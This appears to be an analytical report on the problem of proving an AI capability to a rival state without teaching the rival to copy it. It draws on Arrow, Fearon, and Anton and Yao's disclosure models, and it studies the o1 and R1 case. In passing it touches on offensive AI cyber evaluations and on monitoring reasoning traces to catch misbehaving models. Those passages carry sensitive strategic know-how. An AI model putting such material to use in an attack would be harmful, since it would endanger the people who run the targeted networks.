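# Arrow's information paradox and the disclosure of AI capabilities to a rival state

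## Arrow's argument, and what changes when the buyer is a rival state

Arrow's information paradox, also called the disclosure paradox, is that a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth to him until he has it, and once he has it he no longer needs to pay for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described it in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), while asking why markets spend too little on research. It has since become a standard argument for patents.

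States face a problem similar to Arrow's. A state whose laboratories have built a powerful AI system may want a rival to believe in that system, because a government that believes will bargain differently. But evidence good enough to convince a foreign government may also teach its engineers how to build the same system or defend against it. Governments are already close to disclosing this kind of evidence. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange practices for evaluating and testing advanced models while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing tests could easily lead to comparing results.

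### The paradox in a sale

Arrow states the paradox in one sentence of his chapter, just after explaining that information costs little to reproduce, so any one buyer can resell it and end the seller's monopoly. The paradox is that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he has in effect acquired it for nothing.

The argument depends on two premises: the buyer can judge the information's value only by seeing it, and nothing compels payment after disclosure. If either premise is false, the paradox disappears. A buyer who could judge the value without seeing the content could pay before seeing it. A legally protected seller could explain everything at the first meeting and still charge for every later use. Arrow says that a seller who keeps property rights in the use of the information doesn't face the problem.

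Suppose an inventor finds a cheap additive that lets a glassworks melt sand at a lower temperature, using a fifth less fuel. She has no patent. If she tells a manufacturer only that she can cut his fuel bill, he can't judge whether the claim is true. Arrow thought a buyer in this position might rely on the average value of such information in the past, which may be close to zero for fuel-saving schemes from strangers. If she names the additive and the dose, he believes her, but he can then buy the additive himself without paying her. Nor can she profit by keeping the process secret and using it herself, because she has no furnace.

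The seller could show the manufacturer what her process is worth without revealing how it works. She could borrow a furnace for a week, lock the door, and let him weigh the fuel going in and the glass coming out. In *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information*, Leppälä (2013) uses this possibility to make a general objection to Arrow's argument. People can usually describe what a piece of information is about without giving it away, so the buyer's real doubts are whether the seller has the knowledge and whether she will hand over the true version once he has paid. He therefore offers the value of the knowledge, discounted for both doubts. On this view, a business idea or a screenplay is a special case, because describing it more or less gives away the content.

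That seems right about the glassworks and much else, but the locked door protects less than it appears to, because other people can learn where to search from the result alone. Arrow imagines elaborate tests showing that a metal resists high heat. Another inventor who hears of this and starts testing chemically related metals is already using the discovery. Similarly, the manufacturer who has watched the trial knows that an ordinary furnace can run on a fifth less fuel, so he can put his own chemists to work with much more confidence than before.

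### Why a state wants to be believed

A state with a secret advantage could use it without revealing it. The case for revealing it comes from the theory of bargaining between states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that war is costly to both sides, so some settlement should always leave both better off than fighting. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost them *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. If both are indifferent to risk, A prefers any settlement that gives it more than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B prefers any settlement that gives A less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The shares for A between those two figures form the bargaining range. In Fearon's example, the prize is $100, war costs each side $20, and each side is equally likely to win. War is then worth $30 to each,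 so both prefer any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31.

In the same example, a secret AI capability that raises one side's chance of winning to 95 per cent can lead to war. The stronger state will accept no less than $75, while its opponent still thinks the odds are even and holds out for $30. These demands total $105, more than the $100 available. If the opponent believed in the capability, it would value war at minus $15, and both sides would prefer an $80/$20 split to fighting. A smaller secret advantage does less damage. At 80 per cent, the demands fit within $100, but the stronger state can get at most $70 from an opponent that, if convinced, would give up nearly everything to avoid war. Convincing the opponent can therefore prevent a war or, if the two sides would have settled anyway, get the stronger state better terms.

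A state cannot convince a rival that it has a capability simply by announcing it. Fearon shows that if states can make claims without penalty, and the listener yields more to bigger claims, every state will make the biggest claim and the listener will learn nothing from it. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence", his administration's preferred term for advanced AI, as reported in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He had reason to say this whether or not his government had a capability unknown to Beijing.

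Explaining is no easier, and Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 closely resembles the inventor's visit to the glassworks. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put the chances at even, provided Japan attacked at once. His estimate was better informed, because Japan had far superior intelligence on the Russian forces in the region and its leaders knew what a decade of reform had done for their own untested army. Japan repeatedly offered a compromise, but Russia thought it was in the stronger position and refused. Japan could not convince Russia of its strength, so the two countries fought. The Russians had no reason to believe a bare claim that Japanese troops were good, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

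The danger for Japan was that Russia would prepare, rather than copy. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, treat this as a standing trade-off in long peacetime competitions, where states weigh the political gain from revealing a secret military capability against the loss of its effectiveness in war. They find that states are more willing to reveal a capability when it is doubtful that the adversary could counter it.

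The case for convincing a rival needs two qualifications. First, Gartzke's reply to Fearon, *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis becomes a war is close to random. A convincing demonstration may therefore lower the risk of war, but no one could say that it kept the peace in a given crisis. Second, Fearon himself argues that a state that expects to become much weaker relative to its opponent may prefer to attack now, because the opponent cannot commit to restraint once it is stronger. Evidence that the owner of an AI system is about to pull far ahead could add to that fear. Anyone planning a disclosure has to decide whether to convey present strength or future growth, since convincing a rival of future growth is much more dangerous.

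### From the sale to the signal

The parts of the sale have counterparts between states, and this report uses the terms in the right-hand column with these meanings throughout. A capability is what an AI system can do, not how its makers built it.

| In the glassworks | Between states |
| --- | --- |
| The inventor | The owner: the firm or state that holds the capability and considers revealing it |
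| The manufacturer | The rival: the state that the owner wants to convince, and that could copy what it sees |
| The trial or the explanation | The demonstration: any act meant to convince the rival that the capability exists |
| The price | The concession: what the rival gives up in bargaining once convinced |
| Using the additive without paying | Expropriation: using what the owner disclosed without paying for it, here chiefly by copying |
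| What the manufacturer picks up on the way | Leakage: whatever the demonstration teaches that helps the rival copy or counter the capability |

The match is imperfect, and three of the mismatches matter a great deal.

An inventor selling a process must eventually hand it over, because that is what the manufacturer is paying for. A state seeking a concession can keep its capability, since it only needs the rival to hold a true belief about what the system can do. This weakens the premise that only the content can prove the value, and makes it a matter of how much of the content convincing evidence reveals. That may be very little for some capabilities, but for others it is nearly everything, as it was with Japan's war plan. For example, if an AI system finds unknown flaws in software, naming a flaw in the rival's own network is strong proof of the skill. It also lets the rival repair that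 flaw, though the rival still does not have the system that found it.

The rival is also a competitor, so copying harms the owner directly. If the manufacturer uses the additive without paying, the inventor loses a fee, but she had no furnace and is otherwise no worse off. Leppälä notes that among competing firms, knowledge of how to produce something is typically worth less to each holder as more of them acquire it. The effect is harsher between states, because the concession was given in exchange for the advantage, and copying removes the advantage. In the worked figures, a rival that fully matches the capability brings the odds back to even, and the least the owner would accept falls from $75 to $30. The loss is naturally measured in lead time, the months the rival would need to catch up. A demonstration that cuts the lead from eighteen months to six leaves the owner six months to obtain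 the concession. Rivalry also gives the other side a motive to feign doubt, since doing so may draw out another demonstration.

No court above the two states can order payment. Arrow thought legal protection for information was imperfect, but his inventor could at least hope for a patent. Fearon's states live under what political scientists call anarchy, meaning that no authority can enforce their agreements. A rival that copies owes no damages, and a rival that has promised a concession can take it back. The owner's promises are just as hard to enforce, so a rival that makes a concession today has no assurance against a larger demand next year.

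Still, the lack of a court matters less for the concession than one might expect. A manufacturer who has learned the name of the additive no longer needs the inventor, but a convinced rival still faces a capability it lacks, and it concedes because the alternative looks worse. That reason to concede lasts about as long as the lead does, so the lack of a court matters most for the copying itself and for any concession due after the rival has caught up.

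### What there is to copy in an AI system

How much a demonstration leaks depends on which part of the system it exposes. A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour nobody wrote by hand. Its makers run it on a vast body of examples, mostly text for a language model, and after each batch an automatic procedure slightly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, to improve the program's next guesses. The model consists of these weights and a fairly short program that does the arithmetic, and anyone with a copy can run it on suitable hardware without the owner's help or knowledge. The weights are the nearest thing in AI to the name of the additive, because a copy costs almost nothing and does everything the original does. Some developers publish them deliberately. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such open-weight models, one with roughly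 120 billion weights. But a rival that has the weights may still not know how to produce them. To build the next model, it would also need the training data, the code and the experience of failed attempts, which are separate secrets.

Outputs are what the model returns when someone uses it, such as an answer, a working program or a mathematical proof. An ordinary customer sends a question over a network and gets an output back, while the weights stay on the owner's machines. Outputs correspond to the glass that comes out of the locked furnace room. Although a rival couldn't build a furnace from the glass, it can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.

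Many current models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is intermediate text produced while working through a problem before answering. The owner can show the answer and withhold the trace. A trace exposes more than an answer because it sets out intermediate steps that another model could learn to imitate. OpenAI advises developers who use its open-weight models to filter or summarise raw traces before showing them to users, although its stated worry is false or unsuitable content, not copying. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on reading traces to catch misbehaving models, calls them incomplete representations of how a model reasons. A rival that obtained every trace would have many worked solutions but would still lack the weights that produced them.

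## How much an owner can keep when nothing protects the idea

In several economic models, an inventor keeps a good part of her idea's value without legal protection, although Arrow's argument implies that she should end up with nothing. Economists treat her situation as a game, specifying who moves when, what each party knows and what each stands to gain. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that nobody would want to change alone. James Anton and Dennis Yao worked out most of these models between 1994 and 2008. Each result depends on a few assumptions, and a state that wants to apply it has to check whether they hold between rivals.

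### Telling everything, then threatening to tell a competitor

In *Expropriation and Inventions*, Anton and Yao (1994) consider an inventor who has little money and an easily copied invention that she could sell to either of two competing manufacturers. Only she knows whether the invention is valuable, and she cannot demonstrate its value without giving the invention away. Before explaining it, she could ask for a contract that pays her only if the invention makes money. But if most such offers come from people with nothing valuable to sell, and she has no money to put at risk, a manufacturer will promise her very little. Instead, she explains the invention to one manufacturer, in full and for free, and then asks him for money not to explain it to his competitor, a strategy that Arrow's argument seems to rule out.

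Suppose the glassworks additive is worth 100 in profit to a manufacturer who alone has it, and 30 to each of two manufacturers if both have it. Once the idea's owner has told one manufacturer, he would pay her up to 70 not to tell his competitor, because that is how much profit he would lose. But he only needs to offer about 30, because the competitor would gain 30 from the additive and wouldn't pay her more than that. If he offered only 20, she could sell to the competitor for 25, and both of them would be better off. She therefore gets about 30, and he keeps about 70.

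*Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (Anton and Yao, 2005) explains that the inventor's threat to tell a competitor is credible because both she and the competitor would profit from it. If the manufacturer cheated her outright, she might tell the competitor for revenge, but that wouldn't explain why the manufacturer offers 30 when she might settle for 5. The competitor has not seen the additive, so Arrow's problem seems to arise again when she deals with him. Anton and Yao avoid it by assuming that everyone can observe profits. The competitor can then offer a contract, tied to profits, that an inventor with a worthless additive would not want. The informed manufacturer also uses a contract tied to profits to keep her quiet. He pays her only if he earns the profits of a sole supplier, so she loses her payment if she tells the competitor.

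A state that copied this strategy would explain its AI system to the rival and then demand a concession for not explaining it to a third state. Explaining the system to the rival already gives up too much, because it gives away the lead that gave the rival a reason to concede anything.

The threat is weaker too, because a state that arms a third state also harms itself. Suppose the third state would give the owner something worth 30 for the knowledge, but sharing it would reduce the owner's security by 20. The owner would then gain only 10 by carrying out the threat, so the rival could buy it off for slightly more than 10. If the owner's loss reached 30, it would have no reason to carry out the threat, even if the rival stood to lose 70. So the third state has to be one that would hurt the rival much more than the owner if it had the knowledge, such as a close ally of the owner on the rival's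 border. Even that ally may later change sides or let the weights leak. An owner with such an ally could threaten to arm it without teaching the rival anything, but the rival would have to believe in the capability already, and convincing it was the original problem.

The inventor's payments can still stop when she reveals the idea to someone else, even without a court. A rival state could structure its concession the same way, as a restraint it maintains month by month and drops as soon as the owner breaks the agreement.

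### Showing part to prove the rest

Most sellers reveal only part of what they know. A seller might, for example, show a prototype at a trade fair but keep the drawings private. In *The Sale of Ideas*, Anton and Yao (2002) ask how much such a seller has to reveal and how much she can then charge for the rest.

In this model, the measure of an idea is the chance of success it gives a buyer. Two buyers are trying to develop the same product, and each would succeed with probability *α* without the seller's know-how. The know-how would raise that probability to *θ*, which only the seller knows. A buyer earns a profit of Π if it is the only one to succeed, but if both succeed, price competition leaves them with nothing.

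1. The seller discloses know-how worth *r* to both buyers, who may use it freely. She can hold some back, but she cannot disclose more than she has, so *r* is at most *θ*.
2. Each buyer offers her a contract with two payments, one for the case where the buyer earns Π and one for the case where it earns nothing. The second payment can be negative, so that she forfeits money. The most she can forfeit is her wealth, *L*.
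3. She accepts one contract and tells that buyer the rest.
4. Each buyer succeeds or fails, and the winning buyer settles up with her.

A seller cannot disclose know-how she lacks, so a disclosure proves that she has at least that much, but not that she has more. Someone who knows slightly less could make the same disclosure, claim to be holding just as much back, and collect the same price. A contract that pays the seller well if the buyer succeeds and makes her forfeit money if the buyer fails discourages this. A seller with little left to add knows that the buyer is more likely to fail, so the contract is worth less to her than to someone with a lot in reserve.

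When *L* is less than *α*Π, Anton and Yao's equilibrium has the seller disclose

*r* = *L*/Π + (1 − *L*/*α*Π) × *θ*

and earn, on average, (*θ* − *α*) × *L*/*α*. Put in some numbers. Let the prize be 100, let each buyer have a 20 per cent chance on its own, and let the seller's know-how raise that to 60 per cent. She has 5 to put at risk. She then discloses enough to bring both buyers to 50 per cent, which gives away three-quarters of what she could add. The winning buyer agrees to pay her 45 if it alone succeeds, and takes 5 from her otherwise. It succeeds alone with probability 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent, so she expects 13.5 less 3.5, which is 10. Her know-how was worth 40, and she keeps a quarter of it.

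A bluffer whose know-how is worth only 50 per cent can disclose all of it and pass for the better seller. But the buyer who signs her will succeed alone only 25 per cent of the time, so the same contract earns her 7.5. She would have earned the same amount from the smaller disclosure that suits her real knowledge, so she gains nothing by bluffing.

How much the seller discloses and earns depends heavily on her wealth. With 10 to put at risk, she would disclose less, up to 40 per cent, and earn 20. With 20, she would disclose nothing of use and earn the full 40. With no money, she would have to disclose everything and would earn nothing, as Arrow predicted. Anton and Yao describe disclosure as a costly substitute for a bond.

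Raising the prize doesn't help her. If it doubles to 200 and she still has only 5, she has to disclose up to 55 per cent and still earns 10. A larger prize makes bluffing more attractive, so she must disclose more to distinguish herself from bluffers, which cancels the gain. It cancels the whole gain only because some sellers in the model have nothing of value and must earn zero, but the tendency is bad for an owner with a very powerful AI system. Higher stakes give a weaker state more reason to stage the same demonstration, so the rival has more reason to doubt it.

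Much of the rest does not carry over. The seller needs two buyers bidding against each other, but an owner usually has one rival in mind. Anton and Yao also study a seller who discloses privately to one buyer at a time. Her earnings then come from her threat to disclose publicly, so a state in that position would face the same difficulty as in the 1994 model. The seller also needs someone to collect the forfeit and an outcome that everyone can verify, which in the model is the buyer's profit.

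A state might create a counterpart to the bond by putting at risk something it would automatically lose if it were bluffing. For example, an owner that claimed an AI system could do the work of part of its conventional defence might withdraw that part. The rival might believe the claim because a bluffing state would leave itself exposed. Withdrawing would reveal nothing about how the system works, but it would be dangerous if the system later performed worse than expected. The approach also suits only capabilities that replace something visible.

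Sellers who can protect some of what they know have another way to raise the bond. In their 2005 paper, Anton and Yao find that every seller does better by selling the protected part first than by selling everything together. She can put the money from the first sale at risk in the second, so she needs to disclose less of the unprotected part. An owner might similarly bargain first over something it can physically withhold, then stake what it gains on its later claims.

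### Disclosing to look strong

In both games, the inventor sells her idea and the buyer ends up with it, but a state seeking a concession has nothing to hand over. Two other models fit such a state better, because in them a firm discloses only to change what others believe about it, and its competitors use whatever they learn.

The earlier of the two, *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983), models a firm that wants investors to finance a research project. The firm knows how good its prospects are, but the investors don't. When it publishes part of what it knows, investors revise their opinion and supply capital on better terms, but competitors also learn from the publication and become more likely to finish first. A firm with good prospects accepts this greater risk of losing the race in return for cheaper financing. The trade-off depends on the assumption that the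 firm can communicate its quality only in ways that also give competitors directly useful information. If it could convince investors privately, the trade-off would vanish.

The same thing can happen between states without any government intending it. An AI company that publishes results to attract investors and customers also informs foreign governments. A government planning a demonstration should therefore first find out what its own firms have already disclosed, since the rival may need less convincing, and have less left to learn, than officials assume.

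*Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) leaves out the investors. The firm instead wants to convince its competitor, which can copy what the firm discloses. An owner facing a rival state is in the same position.

Their innovator has found a cheaper way to make a product, and only it knows how low its new unit cost is. It decides whether to take out a patent and how much of its know-how to disclose, up to all of it. The competitor then either copies what was disclosed, risking damages if there is a patent, or keeps the old method. Finally, both firms decide how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. A firm that believes its competitor can produce very cheaply expects a low price and cuts its own output. The innovator therefore gains if the competitor believes its costs are low, much as a state gains when its opponent expects to lose a war. But any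 know-how it discloses to prove this also lowers the competitor's costs.

The innovator's choice depends on the size of the saving. The table applies Anton and Yao's formulas to a market where the price starts at 100 and falls by 1 for each unit sold, the old method costs 60 a unit, and a copier can expect to pay 10 per cent of its revenue in damages.

| Saving per unit | Patent? | Saving disclosed | Share disclosed | What the competitor does |
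| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Yes | 5 | 100% | Keeps the old method |
| 15 | Yes | 10.2 | 68% | Copies and risks damages |
| 30 | No | 8.7 | 29% | Copies what it was shown, free |

A competitor won't risk a lawsuit to copy a saving of 5, so the innovator can publish all of it and lose nothing. An innovator with a saving of 15 has to disclose more than that to prove its saving is bigger. At this level, the competitor profits from copying even after paying damages, which work like a licence fee. The bigger the saving, the more the innovator has to reveal to distinguish itself from innovators with smaller savings.

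The innovator gives up the patent once its saving reaches about 25. It now earns most of its money from producing more cheaply than its competitor, and damages matter little. They matter a good deal to a firm with a saving of 15, so that firm would not give them up. Waiving the patent therefore shows that the saving is large, and the innovator can disclose much less. In the table, it discloses less with a saving of 30 than with a saving of 15, both in absolute terms and proportionally. This is why Anton and Yao find that firms protect large innovations mainly by secrecy where patents are weak.

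States have no patent to waive, and the result changes when the patent is removed from the model. In Anton and Yao's formulas, as expected damages shrink towards zero, every innovator discloses half of its cost saving, however large the saving is. Each further unit disclosed lowers the competitor's own cost, which leads it to produce more. It also convinces the competitor that the innovator's cost is two units lower, which leads it to produce less. The two effects cancel exactly, so the competitor produces as much as it would have without the innovation.

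The innovator loses profit because it has to teach the competitor in order to convince it. With a saving of 30 and no patent law, it would earn 1,111 if it could convince the competitor without teaching it anything, but it earns 803 if it discloses half. It would also earn 803 if it kept quiet and the competitor believed nothing had changed, so the gain from being believed and the loss from teaching cancel out. With the weak patent in the table, which it gives up, it earns 925. The exact tie at 803 comes from the straight-line demand curve, and there is no reason to expect it to hold between governments. Still, the gap between 803 and 1,111 illustrates why an owner should look for proofs that teach little, since one whose only proof is its know-how may gain almost nothing from being believed.

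Anton and Yao also conclude that, in their model, the innovator never drives its competitor out of the market. In the same market, the competitor would shut down if it knew the innovator's cost had fallen below 20. But if a small disclosure were enough to make it shut down, innovators with much smaller savings would make the same disclosure, and the competitor would have no reason to believe any of them. A large disclosure teaches the competitor enough to survive. Similarly, a state that shows a rival very little should not expect the rival to give way completely, because a weaker state could have shown as much.

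Anton and Yao use the Ford Motor Company as a historical example. Between 1913 and 1915, while Ford was introducing the moving assembly line, it let journalists write about its unpatented methods in great detail. One series of articles became a 440-page book. Anton and Yao suggest that Ford may have wanted competitors to see that its costs were extremely low and that fighting it would be unprofitable. The articles left out part of what it took to make the system work, and Ford's efficiency also depended on a volume of sales that nobody else had. Ford may also have signalled its low costs through aggressive prices and a wage of five dollars a day, double the usual rate. Competitors could learn from the high wage that Ford was doing well, but not how to build an assembly line.

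This model and Bhattacharya and Ritter's are the closest to the case of rival states, because in both the firm keeps its innovation and discloses only to be believed, and its competitors can use what it discloses. In the 2004 model, the reward also resembles what an owner gains from convincing a rival state. The competitor produces less because that is its best response to a strong opponent, so the innovator gets its reward without a court to enforce it.

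How well Anton and Yao's model fits a rival state depends on how that state reacts to strength. In the model, the competitor retreats when it thinks the innovator is strong. A rival government may instead spend more on its own AI programme, steal more, or strike early, as Fearon warned a declining state might. If convincing the rival of the owner's strength leads it to race harder, the owner gains by hiding its capability and has no reason to disclose anything. Predicting the reaction requires a judgement about the particular government, and that judgement matters more than any quantity in the model.

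Anton and Yao assume for simplicity that the competitor has done no research of its own, but any state the owner would want to impress plainly has. They discuss this case and argue that partial disclosure would still occur, but they do not solve it fully. A rival with able laboratories may need only a hint to work out the rest. It may also already know most of what a demonstration would reveal, in which case the owner loses less by giving one than the model implies.

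Anton and Yao note that licensing a technology at a surprisingly low fee can send the same signal as waiving a patent. They also mention chemical companies that license an early version of a process and keep the later version for themselves. In a loosely similar way, a laboratory that publishes the weights of an older model may give the impression that it can do so because it has something better. But it may have quite different reasons, such as winning users, so a rival would be unwise to read much into the release.

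### Describing an idea without teaching it

In all of these models, the seller proves what she knows by disclosing usable know-how, so she can prove more only by giving more away. The law professor Burstein (2012), in *Exchanging Information Without Intellectual Property*, objects that real information is seldom like this. It comes in many pieces, some of which show what an idea is worth without showing how to carry it out, and the holder can choose which to reveal. On this view, the disclosure paradox is overstated because it treats every idea like a stock tip, which the seller can't usefully describe without giving it away and having nothing left to sell. Leppälä's reply to Arrow was similar, but Burstein describes how firms actually choose what to reveal.

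His main example, in the Texas Law Review (2012), comes from interviews with the chief executive and the general counsel of a biotechnology firm near Boston. Small firms like this one develop compounds and license them to large pharmaceutical companies, which have the money for clinical trials. The small firm begins with an informal presentation to several possible partners. It tells them which disease the compound is for, which biological targets it acts on and some results from early tests, but not the chemical structure. An interested company signs a confidentiality agreement and sees more of the data on how well the compound works. Once the two sides have outlined a deal, the company sees the raw data, including the toxicity results. At that point the small firm may show the structure to a few people, or to an outside team that evaluates it independently. The company itself gets the structure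 when the parties negotiate the final contract.

The deals go ahead even though Burstein thinks the small firm's patent offers little effective protection. At this early stage, a competitor may be able to design a slightly different compound that the patent doesn't cover. The deals are surprising because anyone who knows the structure can make the compound, so a patent would seem essential.

Burstein is right that the models exclude evidence that convinces a buyer without teaching him much. In Anton and Yao's model, the seller has one kind of know-how, and the buyer can use any part of it that convinces him. The biotechnology firm can show its test results, which are convincing but teach a buyer little, without showing the structure, which would teach him nearly everything. An AI company can likewise choose to show what its system can do rather than how its engineers built it. If the results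 are convincing enough, the amount the owner keeps in the worked example rises from 803 towards 1,111.

The best reply starts with Burstein's other reasons why these deals succeed. Only a few pharmaceutical companies can run large trials, and they compete for compounds, so a company that steals from one small firm will find others unwilling to talk to it. The confidentiality agreements add to this pressure, although the parties almost never take them to court. Burstein thinks they work mainly as a signal that the two firms now owe each other more discretion. The small firm also has a head start of several years in a slow and costly process, so a thief would still be far behind. Burstein offers his examples only as proof that such strategies exist and makes no claim about how common they are.

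The head start is the only one of these supports that is certain to exist between rival states, and in AI it may last only months. Unlike a pharmaceutical company, a state that copies from its main rival loses few future deals, because it wasn't going to get many. Anton and Yao (2008) point out in *Attracting skeptical buyers* that even among firms, sellers often waive confidentiality, because a buyer who doubts that the idea is worth anything may not take part otherwise.

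The early descriptions are also believable partly because the buyer can check them later. A small firm would gain nothing by inventing test results, since the buyer will see the raw data and then the structure before the deal is complete. An owner that never intends to show its weights or training methods cannot offer the rival this check, so its descriptions have to be believable on their own.

That condition is hard to meet. Buyers believe Anton and Yao's seller because a seller with less know-how could not have made the same disclosure, or would have lost by making it. A description of an AI capability has to pass the same test. If a state without the capability could issue the same list of impressive results, the rival should give the list no more weight than a boast. Dividing the information helps the owner only if some piece of it is both hard to fake and of little use to a copier.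 Even then, the piece may show a competitor where to look, as news of Arrow's heat-resistant metal did.

Economists and engineers have tried to build on the separation that Burstein describes. Johannes Hörner and Andrzej Skrzypacz have modelled selling information gradually, with a payment for each piece. Others have proposed letting a buyer's program examine an idea inside sealed hardware that erases it if no deal follows. Both approaches assume that the owner has already worked out what the other side needs to be convinced of. The biotechnology firm could do this easily because every buyer wanted to know whether the compound worked and was safe. A government that says it has a powerful AI system could mean many different things, and the evidence for some of them reveals far more than the evidence for others.

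## Deciding what the rival must believe and what each proof gives away

Before choosing a demonstration, an owner needs to work out exactly what the rival must believe, what minimum evidence would establish it, and what that evidence would teach the rival.

### Stating the claim

An owner can claim that a capability exists, reaches a certain level, works reliably, is cheap, or is ready for use. The table shows these claims for an imaginary system that breaks into computer networks.

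| Claim | Example | Least evidence that would establish it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | It can break into a defended network without human help | One success on a network the owner could not have studied beforehand |
| Level | It can carry out attacks that take a human expert 20 hours | Results on tasks of graded difficulty |
| Reliability | It succeeds nine times in ten | Many trials under the same conditions, with the failures left in |
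| Cost | An attack costs less than $100 | Records or meters showing how much computing each attack used |
| Availability | The armed forces could use it tomorrow | An exercise in which ordinary military staff run it at short notice |

A proof of one of these can easily look like a proof of another. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model o1, gives three scores for it on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. The model solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, 83 per cent when OpenAI took the majority answer from 64 attempts, and 93 per cent when a scoring program chose among 1,000. The 93 per cent score shows what the model can reach with enough attempts, but a user who asked each question once would get 74 per cent.

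The gap was wider in programming. A version of o1 with extra training finished near the middle of the field at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored above the gold-medal threshold. A government that saw only the second result would rightly conclude that the capability exists but could badly overestimate how reliable it is.

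Reliability takes the most evidence to prove. A system that fails one time in ten has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 29 trials without a failure. A rival that wants to be 95 per cent sure of a success rate above 90 per cent therefore needs to see 29 successes in a row. For a success rate above 99 per cent, it needs 299. Each extra trial can leak more information, so the owner should first ask whether the concession depends on reliability. A government that fears a single attack on its power grid may concede even if the system works only one time in five.

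The claim should also state the conditions of the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, and estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports each model's average over ten runs, with a cap on how much text the model may process. At that cap, a run using Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, cost about $85. Those details cover level, consistency and cost. But the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a rival could accept every figure and still doubt that the model could get into the rival's own networks.

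### What a demonstration can leak

A demonstration always reveals that the feat is possible, as news of Arrow's heat-resistant metal did. The owner can't avoid revealing this, because it is what the owner wants the rival to believe. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares the effect to the four-minute mile, which looked achievable once somebody had run it. It gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing the program within seven months, with little public information to go on.

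A demonstration may also hint at the method. When OpenAI announced o1, it kept the model's raw reasoning traces from users, partly for "competitive advantage". But in the same announcement, it attributed the results to large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards for good answers. It also said that performance kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think before answering. Competitors now knew which approach to invest in, though they still had to work out how to do it.

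A rival can also use some outputs for distillation. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training on o1's reasoning. The worry has a basis, since Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on its Claude models' outputs, and researchers have measured how much a copier can gain this way.

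The rival can also learn where the system is weak. In AISI's simulated attack, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A government that saw a rival's attack system stall this way would know which parts of its own networks to harden. An owner can also expose its own side's weaknesses, for example by publishing repairs to software that people still use as proof of its AI's defensive skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users.

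Finally, the access that makes a demonstration convincing may also make the weights easier to steal. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises this problem for proposals that rival states monitor each other's AI projects, because monitoring may also enable industrial espionage. An owner would run the same risk by letting foreign engineers connect equipment to the machines that hold its model. Even a small chance of theft matters, because a 10 per cent chance of losing an 18-month lead is an expected loss of 1.8 months, and the owner loses all 18 months if the theft happens.

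What a proof reveals depends on the claim. One success may show little more than that the feat is possible. Proving reliability produces many outputs and shows where the system fails. Cost is hard to prove because the rival sees the answer but not the computers that produced it, so the owner may have to let the rival inspect its hardware or records, which could reveal the size of the model. An exercise that proves availability may teach the rival little about how to build the system, but it does show how the armed forces would use it.

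### From o1 to R1

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case of a competitor soon matching much of a capability after it became public. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning but publishing a few full examples. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which also reasoned at length before answering, and published its weights. According to the figures Epoch gives, R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, against the 74 per cent OpenAI had reported for o1, and 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, against o1's 77. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a different set of tests, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it did not fully catch up.

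DeepSeek may have learned from o1 and copied it in four months, but we can't establish this from the dates, because they don't show when DeepSeek started. The company also had its own research to build on. Its training relied on GRPO, an efficient form of reinforcement learning that Epoch lists among DeepSeek's innovations. Other laboratories also released reasoning models within months of o1, which could be because o1 had shown them what to attempt or because several were already close.

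No one has settled whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* cites media reports from January 2025 that OpenAI's researchers thought it had. DeepSeek told the referees of its paper that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but it did not publish the training data that would let others check. Even if the denial is accurate, DeepSeek could have used the hints in OpenAI's announcement, or just the news that the approach worked.

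We can't tell whether DeepSeek imitated OpenAI or worked in parallel without knowing what it would have built if OpenAI had said nothing. The best evidence would be DeepSeek's internal plans and experiment records from before September 2024. An owner planning a demonstration faces the same problem in advance because it doesn't know how close the rival already is. Officials can misjudge this badly. According to an account quoted in AI Frontiers, R1 surprised senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

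### How far followers trail

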